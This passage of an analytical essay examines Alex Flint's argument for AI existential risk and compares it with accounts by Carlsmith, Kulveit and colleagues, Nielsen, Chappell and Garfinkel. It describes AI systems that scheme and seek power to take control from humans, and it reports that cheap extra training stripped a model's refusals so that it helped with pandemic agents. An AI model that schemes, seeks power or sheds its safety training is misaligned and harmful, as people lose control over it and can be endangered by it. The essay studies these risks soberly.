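Flint's practical advice would take much more than an hour to follow. He writes that a person can always make a problem their top priority in life and become willing to let go of everything else for it, so that they are ready if a promising course of action appears. This is a lot to ask based on a bare possibility. It could even backfire, since someone who gives up a career too early may lose the skills or money they later need to act.

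The case for intervention gives better guidance about what to do, because it identifies an ability that people lack. Companies and governments that want to agree on a pace need a way to check that the others are keeping to it. Without one, a company that slows down may just lose its market to a rival. Amodei calls evaluators with employee-like access the key step for making such commitments verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has already let such evaluators in. It also used its delay to move staff into security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Nobody has measured how much either step lowers existential risk, but both are better evidence that something can be done than the lack of proof that it's impossible.

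## How did readers respond, and how does the argument compare with others?

Rohin Shah, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, reviewed Flint's essay in the month it came out. In the 27 August 2021 issue of his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, he condensed the essay into four short arguments. He judged that "this sort of argument basically works", though he saw room to quibble with some of the steps.

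Shah's version is easier to defend than the original. He leaves out improvement by trial and error. He also states directly that humanity has made no considered judgement about the best way to roll out AI, whereas Flint inferred this from the market's pace. A reader who distrusts that inference can still check Shah's claim by looking for such a judgement.

Shah thought the argument established only that AI risk is worth looking into, and that people would need "significantly more specific and detailed arguments" to justify the specific things they do about it, especially in alignment. Shah's reading fits the premises better than Flint's own advice about making a problem the top priority in one's life. Later readers also seem to have treated the essay as a starting point. Forum threads that link to it include a 2023 request for succinct explanations of the risk and a 2025 question about introductions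 to AI safety.

Flint reviewed the essay himself for LessWrong's 2021 Review, in which users looked back at that year's posts and voted on them. He thought that progress in machine learning had made his arguments more relevant, and that they applied "much more cleanly to models like GPT-3 and DALL-E" than arguments about agency did. GPT-3 continues text and DALL-E draws pictures from descriptions, and neither behaves much like an agent with long-term plans.

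Flint is right that arguments about agency fit these models badly, but his own argument fits them only in part. Both models needed people to keep them running, just as Google search does, so they fail his test of working without human building-blocks. They come closer to his definition of power. In the same issue of the newsletter, Shah summarised a long report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. Because everyone builds on the same few models, a new ability or risk in one spreads quickly. A small change to such a model can therefore have large effects, even if the model has no goals.

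Flint still took warnings about agency seriously. In a comment on the LessWrong page *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, he agrees with a reader who warned that a model rewarded for appearing to follow a person's intentions would probably learn to pursue something else, and might scheme to seize control.

### A dispute about Michael Faraday

One LessWrong reader gave up on the essay at the claim that quick gains in human power have raised existential risk. The reader could think of only two possible examples, nuclear and biological weapons, and doubted that nuclear weapons could end humanity. The reader argued that most new technology makes people safer because it gives them more ways to cope with threats such as a meteor impact.

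Flint replied that the danger comes from risky technologies in the hands of a "dis-coordinated humanity", and that the precursors of a weapon also raise the risk, as do their own precursors. The reader found this circular and gave the example of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century pioneer of electricity. Faraday's discoveries may have raised existential risk by eventually leading to dangerous AI, but only someone who already believes that AI is dangerous would count them as evidence.

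Flint answered that every existential risk concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Bioweapons, for example, have never caused one, but people still think they pose a risk. He asked whether the level of risk at a given time depends on what people believe at that time. The reader didn't claim that it did, but insisted that the argument "won't convince anyone who isn't already convinced".

Flint can avoid the circular reasoning because he leaves AI out of the count. Electricity also made uranium enrichment and modern biology laboratories possible, so a person who fears nuclear war or engineered pandemics can see some danger in Faraday's work without believing anything about AI. This won't persuade someone who doubts those dangers as well as the danger from AI.

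A different problem with counting precursors is that every dangerous technology has many of them, so almost any past advance would count as having raised the risk, however history went. The same method would also credit Faraday with vaccine refrigerators and asteroid defence.

Flint's remark about coordination is more useful. It connects the growth of human power with the lack of coordination, which his essay discusses in separate cases. More power is dangerous because people can't agree on how to use it, and a well-coordinated humanity could take it up safely. This offers an explanation for the trend he sees in history and allows for gains in power that do no harm. It also adds the assumption that people coordinate badly, but few readers would dispute that.

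### Putting a number on the risk

In his review, Flint suggested that the most useful follow-up would be to contrast his argument with other accounts of AI risk. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report is a good first comparison because it states every assumption and gives each a probability. It concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

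| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that people still want to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
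| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022, about a year after releasing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The result is sensitive to the middle premises. Changing both 40 per cent figures to 60 per cent, as many reasonable people might, raises the total to about 12 per cent. Still, a critic can see which number to dispute, and a grant-maker can compare the total with estimates for pandemics, whereas Flint gives no such figure.

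The two arguments also cover different risks. Carlsmith's total includes only catastrophes in which misaligned systems take power from people. If engineers solved alignment completely, his third premise would fail and those catastrophes would not happen, but the risk Flint describes would remain because people would have powerful systems that do exactly what they are told.

### Losing power by degrees

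Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also assume neither a sudden takeover nor a scheming AI, but they expect people to lose power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, much of that reason disappears. Problems in one institution can then spread to others, for example when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence.

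Kulveit and colleagues' view differs from Flint's on how much control human building-blocks have. Flint stresses how little a building-block has. That is true of one court clerk, but much less true of all the clerks together, or of a country's railway workers during a strike. Kulveit and colleagues think one of the main things keeping institutions tolerable is that they depend on people in general. On their view, removing the human building-blocks is dangerous in itself, and their argument doesn't rely on Flint's premise about history.

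That seems a better use of Flint's most original idea than his own. But it makes his argument somewhat less neutral, because it requires a theory of why institutions serve people. The theory has exceptions, since states have often treated people terribly while depending on their labour.

The two accounts can both be true of different people. The owners of an automated company may gain a great deal of power while its former employees lose theirs, so "humans gain power" describes only the owners. For Flint, the warning sign would be a rapid increase in what people can do with AI, even if everyone shared in it, while for Kulveit and colleagues it would be a slow decline in how much people are needed.

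### Making destruction cheap

Michael Nielsen is closer to Flint in locating the danger in power, but he explains how that power would do damage, while Flint relies on a trend. The damage would come from a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the possibility that it does the vulnerable world hypothesis. Superintelligent AI would speed up science so much that people might find such a recipe in a few years instead of centuries.

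Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks such an AI to design and help release a deadly virus. Such cults have existed. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people but lacked the competence to kill millions, and Nielsen fears that AI would supply that competence.

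A developer could train the AI to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this training will keep working. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen also expects armies, some open-source groups and people who value truth to want models with fewer restrictions, and a single unrestricted copy might be enough to give someone the help that other models refuse.

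The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that people have usually let new technology spread and dealt with problems as they came up. For instance, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Governments could likewise control the equipment for making viruses. Nielsen thinks this approach will work well in the short term, but only while institutions can keep up. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

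This supports Flint's claim about speed better than the history in his essay does, because a faster gain in power leaves people less time to build defences. Like Flint, Nielsen concludes that enhanced human brains would pose the same problem as machines, but his reason is that both would make dangerous discoveries easier.

Nielsen's explanation relies on stronger assumptions about AI. The argument starts by supposing that superintelligence already exists, outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task and can act in the physical world. It also depends on whether nature contains a recipe for ruin, which thinking about AI cannot settle.

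### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell assumes less than any of these writers. The central idea of his post *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* is in its heading, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. The argument doesn't depend on a historical trend. Anyone who can't rule out superintelligence, and can't be sure that it would go well, already has a reason to be careful and to learn more.

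An argument this general may apply too widely, since almost anything might turn out to be catastrophic and nobody can investigate every possibility. Chappell therefore needs a reason to think that superintelligence is a realistic possibility now. A sceptic in the discussion of the post objected that machine learning is extremely inefficient and that models can't identify which abilities they lack. The reply was that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in decades when AI has just surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think more of the same could soon produce it. It is correspondingly unlikely to arrive before such signs appear, or centuries afterwards.

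That is a sensible way to set a rough probability, and it relies on evidence about AI that would not apply to just any imagined danger. But it concerns when superintelligence might arrive and does not address how likely superintelligence is to do harm.

| Argument | Main assumptions | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Flint | People will build powerful systems that run without them and will gain power quickly; such gains tend to raise risk | Concern about the pace of AI, and better coordination |
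| Carlsmith | AI systems will plan, seek power against human wishes, and succeed | A probability of catastrophe, and work on alignment |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions serve people largely because they depend on them | Keeping human influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Nielsen | Superintelligence will exist and may make mass destruction cheap | Defences against dangerous technologies, whoever uses them |
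| Chappell | Superintelligence is a real possibility, and it might go badly | Caution and more research |

The arguments at the top and bottom of the table are hard to refute, but they are the least useful for choosing between projects. A researcher can learn why alignment matters from Carlsmith's third premise, while a reader who has only Chappell's argument would still have to work that out.

### Does the argument survive because it is vague?

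Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, has raised a problem that applies particularly to low-assumption arguments. He noted that people who study existential risk worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks that when people first hear about any of a number of possible dangers, it is reasonable to give it roughly a 10 per cent chance of leading to existential catastrophe by default. How that estimate then changes depends on how much anyone can find out about the danger.

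Suppose researchers begin with twenty such dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real, and settle the truth about ten of them. They should expect to find one real danger and nine false alarms, which they can then forget. The ten they can't analyse stay at 10 per cent. Most of the remaining worries will therefore be ones they can't analyse, even if those were never any worse than the others.

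Climate researchers can test their models against past temperatures and study how species coped with earlier changes. Nobody can do the same for a world full of powerful systems that run without people, so an argument about such a world could go unrefuted for years because nobody has found a way to check it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about AI risk more broadly. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the matter. They say they want to engage with their critics but can't find a standard argument to answer or a single text that unites the AI safety community. Flint tried to provide such a common core, but an argument that applies to every scenario is hard to test against any one of them.

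The best reply to Garfinkel's point is that ten unresolved dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real, should still include one real danger on average, the same number as in the ten that researchers settled. Vagueness is no reason to lower the estimate, provided the estimate was fair to begin with. But people can invent vague dangers much faster than anyone can investigate them, and most of those invented dangers have less than a 10 per cent chance of being real.

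Parts of Flint's argument can also be checked. Anyone can find out whether an AI system would keep working if its human staff stayed at home. His claim that AI was spreading at the economic default rate has needed amending since 2021, so the argument is not completely unfalsifiable. Garfinkel's complaint applies most strongly to the premise about history, especially if Flint counts every precursor of a dangerous technology as part of the danger.

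### If people are the weak point

A reader could also accept much of what Flint says and use it to object to the usual work on AI risk. If the trouble lies in what people do with AI, the objection goes, effort should go into people and their institutions instead of into preventing a takeover by machines. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the argument from human frailty and examine it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

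This is hardly an objection to Flint's own view, since he says that what humanity lacks is the ability to coordinate. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to use his essay to justify alignment research, because a perfectly obedient machine would, if anything, make the teenager in his analogy more dangerous. Shah's warning that alignment needs more specific arguments applies here, and Carlsmith's report offers some.

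The objection wrongly assumes that people can repair institutions separately from AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI will weaken the institutions that the objection tells people to rely on. A reformer might spend ten years improving the civil service, only to see the government replace most of it with software. Institutions also need technical help to govern AI, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on dangerous abilities that nobody can measure.

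Some technical work would also protect people from their own failings. Flint's wise genie, for example, would refuse the teenager a disastrous wish. Building one would be a harder alignment problem than building a machine that obeys. Nielsen's doubts about refusals apply to the genie too, because somebody else could build one that grants every wish. Institutions would again have to stop that person.
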